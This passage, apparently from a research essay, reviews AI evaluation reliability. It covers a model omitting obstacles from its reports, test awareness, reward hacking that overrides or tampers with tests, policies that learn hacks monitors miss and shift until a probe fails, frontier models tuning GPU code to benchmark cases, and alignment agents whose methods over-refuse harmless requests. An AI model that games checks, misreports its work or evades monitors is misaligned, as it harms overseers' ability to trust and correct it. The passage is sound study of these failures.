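*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main findings on the new model from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the flagship released in September, on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These findings do not compare it with the model that OpenAI shelved.

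To judge how much the later pass is worth, outsiders would need to know how many candidates OpenAI tested between the two, including unnamed intermediate versions. The number wouldn't matter if the candidates were independent draws, but successive versions of one model family are far from independent. Each extra candidate may also have produced another failure report.

They would also need to know what OpenAI changed. GPT-6.2 Astra could be a fresh training run or GPT-6.1 Astra with further training, and the new training could have included scenarios like the ones the old model failed. In an earlier case, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity evaluation compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI responded by strengthening its alignment training and building a new test from the evaluation's hardest tasks. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6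 Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra behaves better in situations of this kind, but how far the improvement extends to other situations depends partly on how closely the new training resembled the test.

The test and the pass mark also have to be the same, or the two verdicts aren't comparable. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. Updates often improve a test, but readers then have to check which version produced each score. They also have to check which version of the model was tested. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch. Outsiders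 would want to know which alignment results predate those changes.

A public record of this kind exists for one safeguard. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator SecureBio, covers a benchmark of requests for help evading DNA order screening. With OpenAI's external biology filters switched off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. The updated variant refused 100% of the requests.

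This test measures refusals rather than alignment, and variants with the full production safeguards refused every request throughout. But the record includes what failed, when OpenAI learned of it and the retest result. The 100% is strong evidence that OpenAI fixed the fault for these requests. New requests of the same kind would test whether the fix is general.

Even a complete record wouldn't show what a pass means if the model can tell it is being tested. In findings that Mowshowitz reproduces, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. This awareness could make misaligned models pass more often even if nobody had learned anything from earlier failures. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he regards scores that stay about the same as a step backward.

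Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but objects that a private company shouldn't make that decision. An outside body could check a good deal without publishing any test scenarios. It would need a few scenarios on which the developers had never received feedback, and a log of every candidate tested that records the verdict, what the developers learned from it and what they changed next.

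## Controlled experiments on filtering and hill-climbing

Whether discarding bad outputs is safer than penalising them depends on how training responds, and the calculations above relied on guesses about that. Several experiments from 2026 measure this response on a small scale. Researchers give a model a task with a known loophole, so that they can count the outputs that exploit it, and then filter or penalise those outputs. In other experiments, an agent improves a program or a training method by trying changes and keeping those that raise a score, which is called hill-climbing.

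### A perfect screen that didn't stop hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests would check its solution. If the model defined its own run_tests in its answer, that function replaced the real tests, so a wrong solution could pass. Without countermeasures, hacking became dominant in all ten training runs.

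The researchers then used the true labels to screen out every hack, so no hack earned the policy any reward. Hacking still took over in four of ten runs, which in most cases means that hacks came to outnumber correct answers.

An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward. Wong and colleagues conclude that screening did not remove behaviour closely related to hacking. It also imposed no penalty, so training gave the model no signal that hacking was bad.

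Screening may even have made replacing the tests look better than it was. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the tests, and its replacement tests always pass. An answer earns 3.5 points if it passes and 0.5 if it runs but fails. Answers that leave the tests alone earn 1.1 points on average, while those that replace the tests earn 3.5, because only the correct ones survive the screen. Training therefore reinforces replacing the tests, and once the model usually does this, most of its wrong answers are hacks. In the real runs some replacement tests failed, which would weaken this effect.

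The policy only had to repeat what the answers that passed this screen had in common, and it couldn't have learned about a blind spot in the screen because there was none.

A broader screen can do better. In a second task, the model answered medical questions and got half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Wong and colleagues screened its answers with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They made the probe so sensitive that it flagged 48% of acceptable answers in a test, and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. Agreement with wrong suggestions fell by 22 points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. A similar combination reduced hacking by only 9 points in a third task, which involved writing biographies.

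### Cleaning the data before training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) had more success with filtering. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a list of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle, or rewriting the test so that everything passes.

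The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by tampering. They fine-tuned smaller models on this data and then trained them with reinforcement learning, again rewarding whatever passed. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was first fine-tuned on the contaminated data, it ended up hacking on 96% of puzzles.

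When the researchers removed the tampered solutions before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, the best result of any condition.

This seems to contradict the LeetCode result, but the experiments differ in three ways. The first is the model's starting tendency. Qwen3-4B found the LeetCode loophole in every unscreened run, whereas Qwen2.5-7B needed examples before it exploited the Countdown loophole, and cleaning the data kept it from learning to do so. Khalifa and colleagues did not test whether cleaning the data would help either of the two models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

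The second difference is where the data came from. o4-mini wrote the Countdown solutions once, so a hack the researchers removed could not return. In the LeetCode runs, the policy wrote new answers at every step, so any increase in test replacement put more hacks in the next batch for the screen to remove.

The third is how much of the behaviour the filter caught. o4-mini tended to cheat when it couldn't find a solution, so removing wrong answers that passed the tests probably removed nearly all the tampering. The LeetCode model, by contrast, often replaced the tests even when its solution was right.

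The Countdown-Code results also vary a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. Three smaller models hacked sooner when the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples rose from 5% to 10% or 20%. A 1.2% share of hacks is therefore not a general danger threshold.

### Penalties and what the monitor misses

Khalifa and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the one-point reward whenever the model hacked, so hacks still earned more than failures but less than honest solutions. All three penalties brought hacking below 20% while honest performance kept improving. In this task a program can detect every hack by checking the files for forbidden changes, so the policy cannot switch to a hack that goes undetected.

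Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same task with a monitor that caught every hack of one kind and none of the others. Penalising the flagged hacks eliminated them, so the hacking rate measured by the monitor fell to zero. But the policy, a version of Qwen3-8B, hacked in ways the monitor couldn't catch in about 26% of its outputs, up from less than 3% before this training. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

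In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, discarding flagged outputs had much the same effect as penalising them. Both methods almost eliminated the hacks that the monitor could catch but left high rates of those it could not catch.

Ward and colleagues also tested filtering on a fixed training set in which half the examples were hacks. They assumed that a monitor had found a fifth of the hacks, and removing those left a set that was still 44% hacks. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on this filtered set hacked on more than about 5% of new tasks, while one trained on perfectly filtered data stayed below that. The comparison used one training run per method and 99 test tasks.

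The researchers deliberately chose reinforcement-learning tasks in which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. The results also don't show that the policies worked out what the monitor was checking, since doing more of whatever earned reward would have had the same effect.

Wong and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations. They compared real monitors, whose mistakes followed patterns, with simulated monitors, which they made wrong at random by flipping some of the true labels. Before training, one real monitor, a probe, was 76% accurate, and the other, a language-model judge, was 86% accurate. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy.

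Incentives explain why the 90% monitor worked. A successful hack earned 3.5 points but had a 90% chance of a 3-point penalty, so its expected reward was 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt had an expected reward of about 1.25 points, allowing for false alarms. By the same calculation, hacking has the higher expected reward once accuracy falls below about 83%, so the result for the 70% monitor is harder to explain by incentives alone.

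A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes only if they follow a pattern, because random mistakes make no kind of hack safer than any other. When the judge was not part of training, 42% of hacks included a comment admitting that the code was broken or unfinished, and the judge caught such hacks more often. When training included the judge's penalties, that share fell to 6%. In three runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training.

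Three other judges not used in the training lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same outputs. So most of what the policy learned was not specific to one judge. An overseer gains little by keeping a second judge secret if both judges make the same mistakes.

Penalties worth half the reward for a correct solution failed to stop hacking. When Wong and colleagues set the penalty at twice that reward and scaled it with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model producing wrong answers that the probe didn't flag. Another side effect of penalties was that the model's internal activity shifted until the probe stopped working. Screening with a probe avoided this shift, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had never been able to recognise.

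### GPU programs tuned to their tests

In the next experiments, the overseer scores finished work, and nobody trains the model that produces it. Gallego, whose theorems on comparison attacks appeared earlier, asked three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) to speed up GPU programs. The tasks came in two suites, with 10 in scientific computing and 12 in cryptography.

Each run repeated the propose-and-compare loop for 10 to 15 rounds, and in each round the model saw the best program so far and its results on the measured configurations. After the last round, Gallego tested the best program on a configuration not used in the search, such as a different problem size. The instructions required programs to work for any configuration, and nothing in them encouraged cheating.

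In 53 of 65 runs, the winner was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53 runs (30%), the winner gave wrong results on the unseen configuration or was less than 5% faster there.

In the most striking case, Claude Opus 4.7 sped up a step in a cryptographic proof by a factor of 8.14. All the measured configurations set a parameter called the degree to 2, and the winning program had a special fast route for that value. The model referred to degree 2 in its notes as "the benchmark case". On the unseen configuration, which used degree 3 and different arithmetic, the program ran at 0.90 times the speed of the one it started from.

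Gallego sorted the failures by cause and added four winners that passed only after the model had written code for an unseen configuration that the instructions disclosed by mistake:

| What happened | Wins | Example: measured speed-up | Same program, unseen configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast for measured configurations, neglected for others | 9 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong results in code the search never ran | 2 | 36.5× | Incorrect |
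| A general strategy that suited only the measured cases | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| A real improvement with no room to show it | 2 | 1.40× | 1.01× |
| Code written for the disclosed configuration (counted as passes) | 4 | 10.4× | 15.7× |

The 30% figure includes two failures that involved no gaming, because the hardware was already running at its limit on the unseen configuration. Leaving them out gives 14 of 53, or 26%. Adding the four disclosure cases to those 14 gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

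Much of the information the models exploited was disclosed to them. The feedback listed results for each configuration separately, so the models didn't have to infer from the scores which configurations counted. GPT-5.5's explanation of one shortcut included the statement that "the benchmark sizes are already known". A rule against shortcuts didn't prevent them. The instructions for the proof task forbade fixing the configuration's values in advance, so the winning program read the degree when it ran and took the fast route if the degree was 2.

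One failure did not depend on such knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a routine for multiplying numbers in a special arithmetic, which doubled the program's speed on the measured configurations. The unseen configuration called the same routine 15 times instead of three, ran out of fast memory and dropped to about a third of the original speed. The model's reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned that configuration. The search kept the change because it sped up the configurations Gallego measured, and nothing in the search could reveal the slowdown on the unseen one.

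The scoring rule also favoured some programs that did worse even on some measured cases. In a physics simulation, one winner was 4% slower than the starting program on the two larger grids and won because it was faster on the smallest.

All the runs used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and Gallego ran each combination of model and task only once. Even if we treat the 53 wins as independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 20% to 44%. Differences between the three models mean little with so few runs.

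Three repeat runs show which results can vary by chance. In the proof task, the new program was again faster on the measured configurations (5.3×) and slower on the unseen one (0.89×), but it used a different shortcut. In the second task, the program generalised well both times. In the third task, the multiplication routine, no new version beat the starting program, although one had in the original run.

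The classification also depends partly on judgement. A language model graded the cases, and Gallego reviewed the grades. A second model, which hadn't seen the grades, agreed on 15 of 21 cases, and on 18 of 21 when it only had to separate gaming from innocent causes.

### Removing one piece of information

The instructions for three tasks had accidentally revealed the unseen configuration, which led to the cleanest test of how information affected these searches. Gallego reran all three models on these tasks, once with the disclosure and once without, and kept the scoring and the selection rule the same.

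With the disclosure, four of the nine winners contained code written specially for the unseen configuration, but none did without it. This is good evidence that the models used the disclosed information, because selection pressure alone did not produce such code.

With the information removed, the overall pass rate was eight of nine, up from seven of nine. In three of the four cases, the special code had been unnecessary, because the program that replaced it ran as well or nearly as well on the unseen configuration.

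The exception was GPT-5.5 on a task from lattice cryptography. On the unseen configuration, its program ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise. But the other two models did better on the same task without the disclosure. Claude Opus 4.7 went from incorrect results to 2.29 times the original speed, and Gemini went from 0.54 times to 2.17 times. With one run per condition, chance could account for much of GPT-5.5's drop.

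Hiding a case is also less effective when the case is easy to guess. In one run without the disclosure, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the unseen configuration, because that configuration was part of a published standard. The model tuned the code for all the sizes it covered, and the program generalised well.

### Automated alignment researchers

Agents can also hill-climb on tests of alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme that tried this for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model. They aimed to raise the model's score on three to five benchmarks without damaging its general abilities.

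The agents knew the benchmarks' names and received a score for each, but never saw the test items. A held-out benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, measured whether the improvement carried over. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark.

The held-out benchmarks varied in how demanding they were, so the ten successes out of ten include tests that differed greatly from the original ones and tests that differed only slightly. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the held-out test moved from text to an agent using tools. For power seeking, it used unseen games from a collection the agents had already optimised on.

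The gap is clearest in a narrower experiment, in which Chen and colleagues asked a team to improve a model's score on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two related benchmarks that the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% of that distance on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

They repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the distance on its own benchmark, depending on the team. On the tests each team hadn't seen, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero for all three winners.

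These gaps compare performance on one benchmark with performance on others, not with fresh items from the same benchmark, so they are not score inflation. The agents may have learned something true about a whole benchmark, such as the form its attacks take, that didn't apply to other benchmarks. The improvement might have held up well on fresh items in the same format.

A single benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, the highest-scoring methods often made the model refuse harmless requests too. On one of them, methods that failed an additional check for this closed 80% of the distance, compared with 29% for those that passed. An agent can benefit from this flaw without knowing anything about individual test items, because refusing everything raises the score on any test that contains only harmful requests.

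A separate check was meant to stop agents from damaging general abilities, but it used 200 prompts for instruction-following, so it rejected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 tries. This could have happened without the agents knowing the limit, because nothing in the selection process discouraged losses too small for the check to catch.

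A higher place on the leaderboard didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues tested methods for reducing deception in open-ended conversations, scored from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The researchers tested only four methods for each of the two failures, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

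A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same kind of model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky rerun can raise the best score even though the agent has learned nothing about the test. Only one of the 26 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Ten flagged methods imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and none of those reached the top three.

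### Weights, selection and prompts

A grader can influence the model's weights, the text of a prompt or program, or only the set of outputs that the overseer keeps. Which of these it influences determines how long the influence lasts and how easily someone can find it.

If an overseer only selects outputs from a frozen model, the influence ends when the selection does.

A prompt can carry information about the grader from one task to the next without changing the weights, as it did in Wahi's defect-finding system. But anyone could read that prompt and delete the words the judge favoured. The automated alignment researchers kept a similar record in notes and a shared forum. A team working on sycophancy closed 23% of the distance to a perfect score with the forum and 17% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

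Programs are harder to inspect than prompts. A text search for code that checks a configuration's value would find the fast route for degree 2 in Gallego's proof task, but not the multiplication routine, which contained no such check and failed only when someone ran it on a different configuration.

Changes to the weights can carry over furthest to new tasks. After training their models on the arithmetic puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues gave them ordinary programming problems from the benchmark HumanEval. Of the solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, 41% cheated, compared with 4% before any training. Hacking models had typically rewritten the test on the puzzles, but on the new problems they copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code, so training had taught them something more general than a single method of cheating. Penalising hacks on the puzzles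 also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% for Qwen2.5-7B with the largest penalty. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

These studies can't establish which route reveals most about an overseer's criteria, because they used different models, graders and tasks. None tested the same feedback on a model whose weights could change, a model that could rewrite its prompt, and a frozen model whose outputs someone selected.

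### Where the information bounds apply

None of these experiments measured how many bits a policy or agent learned about its overseer. We can still calculate upper limits for some of them, which helps show what the bounds explain.

In the LeetCode experiment, each monitor verdict carried at most one bit, whether it was used for screening or for a penalty of 1.5, 3 or 6 points. Hacking rates still differed widely across these cases, which varied in how strongly each verdict pushed the policy. A full run contained 102,400 answers and so up to 102,400 bits of verdicts. Picking one grader out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits, so the limit of one bit per verdict was too loose to protect the overseer.

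In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the filter accepted nearly all of o4-mini's solutions, so each accepted solution revealed less than a tenth of a bit about the test. The filter also made no kind of solution more than about 5% more common. Even though it revealed and changed so little, it let through hacks that o4-mini had written, and reinforcement learning later amplified them.

The bounds show why the automated researchers' methods needed a held-out test. A typical benchmark had about 200 items, and each team scored roughly 150 methods. If a team had fixed all its methods in advance and picked the best, average score inflation on one such benchmark would be at most 11 points. But the agents read each score before designing the next method. Counting every possible transcript of 150 exact scores gives a limit of 141 points, which is larger than the whole scale, as is the limit for Gallego's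 programs.

The bounds in all these cases are illustrations, since no result could have contradicted them. Simulated attacks, such as the one on a sealed audit, come closer to a real test because researchers control the feedback and can measure the score on fresh items. An equivalent test with language-model agents would keep the model, the tasks and the number of rounds the same and vary only the feedback, from a one-bit comparison to full results for every case. It would need hundreds of test cases instead of Gallego's three per task, and fresh cases of the same kind to measure score inflation. Researchers could use cases of a different kind to check whether the agents had learned something that applied only to that test.

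## What reused benchmarks and leaderboards show

Researchers have reused a few public tests for years with almost none of the protections described earlier. In theory this could have inflated scores enormously, but researchers who checked older benchmarks and competitions found little inflation. Their results are weaker evidence about language models, whose tests are often smaller and whose developers can try many versions in private.

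### Rebuilding two famous tests

ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny images in ten. After both had been heavily used for nearly a decade, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the original procedure, taking new images from the original sources and giving the people who checked them the original instructions. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

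Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The drop has three possible parts:

old score − new score = inflation from adapting to the old images + difference in difficulty + chance.

Chance accounts for only about one point of the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet set. Newer models tended to lose less than older ones. If adaptation were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because researchers had had longer to tune them to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on an original test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

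Those slopes are less impressive than they look, because making a test harder lowers a nearly perfect score by fewer points. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which images vary in difficulty and classifiers in skill, both on a normal scale. If we convert their CIFAR-10 accuracies to that scale, the best classifier (98.4% on the original test, 95.5% on the new one) and a much weaker one (85.6% and 73.1%) both fell by 0.45 units. A uniform increase in difficulty would therefore produce the slope of 1.7 even if newer models were no more robust. On ImageNet, the best classifier fell by 0.36 units and the much older AlexNet by 0.31. That difference would allow for about 1.5 percentage points of extra inflation in the newer classifier's original score, but it is small enough that chance could also explain it.

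The test's difficulty depended heavily on how the images were chosen. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten workers whether each candidate image belonged to its category. For their main ImageNet test, they matched the original's share of yes answers as closely as they could, and accuracy averaged 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they used only the images with the highest share of yes answers, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original.

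These results make growing inflation unlikely, but Recht and colleagues note that they can't rule out a constant amount. If years of reuse had raised every model's score by three points, the ranking and the slope would look much the same.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions largely avoid the problem of difficulty because they usually split one test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers to both parts but see only their public score until the competition ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

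In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, private scores rose in step with public ones. The largest, with 35,247 submissions, showed little sign of overfitting even among the top 10%. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, which had 24,532 submissions and about 60,000 public items, the public scores of the top 10% were about a point too high. With the same number of submissions and one bit of feedback from each, the majority-vote attack would gain about 20 points on 60,000 yes-or-no questions, but one attacker would have to collect all the feedback.

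A finer statistical test found traces of adaptation. The gaps between public and private scores were most consistent with chance for each team's first submission and least consistent for the top 10%, as mild overfitting would produce. But the test assumes that submissions are independent, which may not hold because many teams use the same software.

Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, one drew its test data from only seven people, and three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. Small tests produce noisy gaps, but theory also predicts the most overfitting on them, so the reassuring result applies mainly to large tests.

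With enough effort, contestants can overfit the public leaderboard of a large competition. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition on detecting Higgs bosons in which the team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team's public results had a sharp peak where its private results had none. These two facts are better evidence of overfitting than the team's fall to eighth place, which proves little because the top ten were close together.

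Later results are also mixed. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together over time, with considerable variance. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle tasks, compares their scores with the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

### Why there was so little overfitting

When models make similar errors, chance produces smaller gaps between their scores. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that any two were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, on average. With independent errors, the figure would have been 62%. Only the images on which two models differ can put one ahead, so for two equally good models, the extra agreement makes the typical lucky lead about 37% smaller.

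With the union bound alone, about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, can all be scored to within one point of their true accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 images. Taking the similarity between models into account raises that number only about fourfold, though a stronger assumption about which images are easy raises it to around 100 million. Mania and colleagues also prove a result for models built in response to earlier scores, but they could not fully check its assumption. The result requires similarity among all the models that researchers might have built after different scores, and similarity could be measured only among models that were actually built.

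Tests with many possible answers are also harder to exploit. Someone who guesses at random among 1,000 categories gets about 50 of 50,000 images right, give or take seven, so scores barely differ between guesses and reveal little about the correct answers. With 50,000 yes-or-no questions, scores from random guessing typically vary by about 112. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove that the number of queries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of categories.

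A real attacker can start from a good model, which narrows the choice to a few plausible categories per image. With that advantage, the best attack Feldman and colleagues found gained about three points on ImageNet from 5,000 queries. A majority vote on the same number of yes-or-no questions would gain about ten points from one bit per query. But the number of categories can't fully explain why overfitting is low, because 40 of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure normally used for yes-or-no predictions, and they showed little overfitting too.

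Ordinary researchers also don't try to extract everything a test reveals. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) models an analyst whose knowledge changes with each result according to fixed rules. Depending on those rules, its bounds on inflation range from the level for attempts fixed in advance up to the level for a determined attacker. Blum and Hardt had earlier suggested that researchers follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they pay attention only to models that beat the previous best. Both theories of behaviour are plausible, but neither the image tests nor the Kaggle scores show how much information researchers ignored.

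Some of this protection is weaker for language models. Many of their tests have only four options per question. By the reasoning above, such tests need perhaps twice as many queries as tests with yes-or-no questions, not 500 times as many. Some tests are also very small, such as the AIME mathematics contest, which has 30 questions a year. A developer that automates its search for better scores may also behave more like the attacker in the theory than like a researcher in 2019.

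### Choosing among private versions

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, lets people ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time. Users submit new questions every day, so there is no fixed answer key to learn.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and could choose which one's score to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. This is best-of-n applied to whole models, so the published score may be partly luck.

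To see how much luck affected scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the difference is within the expected noise. That is right, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer with many private attempts benefits from this noise.

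The experiment also shows why similarity between models doesn't help here. Two copies of an ImageNet model would get exactly the same score because they are tested on the same images. On Chatbot Arena, each copy gets different questions and voters, so their scores can differ by chance.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects that gain to fade as new votes come in.

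Part of the disagreement is about whether to count only luck or also real differences in quality between variants. If 50 equally good models each received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high, so LMArena's figure is about right for luck alone. But real variants differ in quality. Suppose 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting noise has a standard deviation of 11, roughly as in the experiment with identical copies. The top scorer will score about 46 points above the average variant, with 35 points from higher quality and 11 from luck.

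LMArena considers the real part a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters prefer better answers. But a rival that tests only one version gets neither the 35 points nor the 11. LMArena says every developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, found no private tests by academic laboratories in the period they examined.

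LMArena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog that this ignores the main problem, which is that a developer can release whichever version scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

Singh and colleagues want every score published and a limit on private variants, for example three at a time. LMArena planned instead that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. If selection has inflated a score based on 3,000 votes by 11 points, adding 2,000 fresh votes reduces the inflation to about seven points, while using only the fresh votes would remove it.

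### Learning what voters ask

Private testing also gives developers data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To see what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with a language model as the judge:

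| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena points out that ArenaHard, unlike Chatbot Arena, has fixed questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues defend using it by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still overstate what a model gains from training on similar prompts. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but weaker evidence of how many points it would add on Chatbot Arena.

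Repeated questions probably explain only a small part of the gain. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near copies. If the overlap with ArenaHard was similar and the trained model won on every repeated prompt, repeats would account for at most seven of the 26 points it gained in win rate. The rest would have to come from learning what Arena users tend to ask and which answers the judge prefers.

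### Practice for the test

Training for a kind of task can also create differences that look like progress. As described earlier, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the advantage of newer language models over older ones by giving them all the same practice. They also recreated the advantage by training only some of the older models on similar tasks. The resulting gap between those models and the other older ones was slightly larger than the original gap, and giving both groups further practice removed it.

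Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models trained for mathematical reasoning. Suitable practice material is hard to find, and the choice of material changed one model's MATH-500 score by more than 16 points. So they instead trained each model on one question with a known answer, and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, the model answered each question several times and earned a reward for each answer that matched its most common one.

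In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points higher than the original. The gap almost disappeared after every model had received this practice. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage.

Memorisation may explain this result, because there are signs, described earlier, that a Qwen maths model had already been trained on many of the MATH-500 problems. Practice on them might help the original model recall the answers. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of the questions and testing on the other half, but this wouldn't reveal memorisation if both halves were in the original training data. They saw a similar pattern in Llama models, which makes memorisation less likely to be the full explanation.

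Both studies show that a higher score may be easy to reproduce, and that it is weak evidence of how well a model will do on tasks it hasn't been trained for. Neither shows that the gains from practice are fake. A model that can already do multiple-choice questions is more useful for that purpose than one that still needs practice.

### Telling the causes apart

A high score on a public test can come from leaked test items, from selection among variants or from training for that kind of task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) distinguishes several ways test information reaches a model. Training and test items may share a source, some training items may be near copies of test items, or developers may query the same test repeatedly. A search for matching text finds exact copies but can miss paraphrased test items, and it can't detect repeated queries.

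Fresh items separate some of these causes but not others:

| Cause | Effect on fresh items of the same kind | Evidence that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | The advantage disappears | The training data, or signs that the model can recite the questions |
| Selection among variants | The lucky part disappears and the real part remains | A log of every version tested and its score |
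| Training for the kind of task | The advantage remains | Equal practice for all models, or the same questions in another format |

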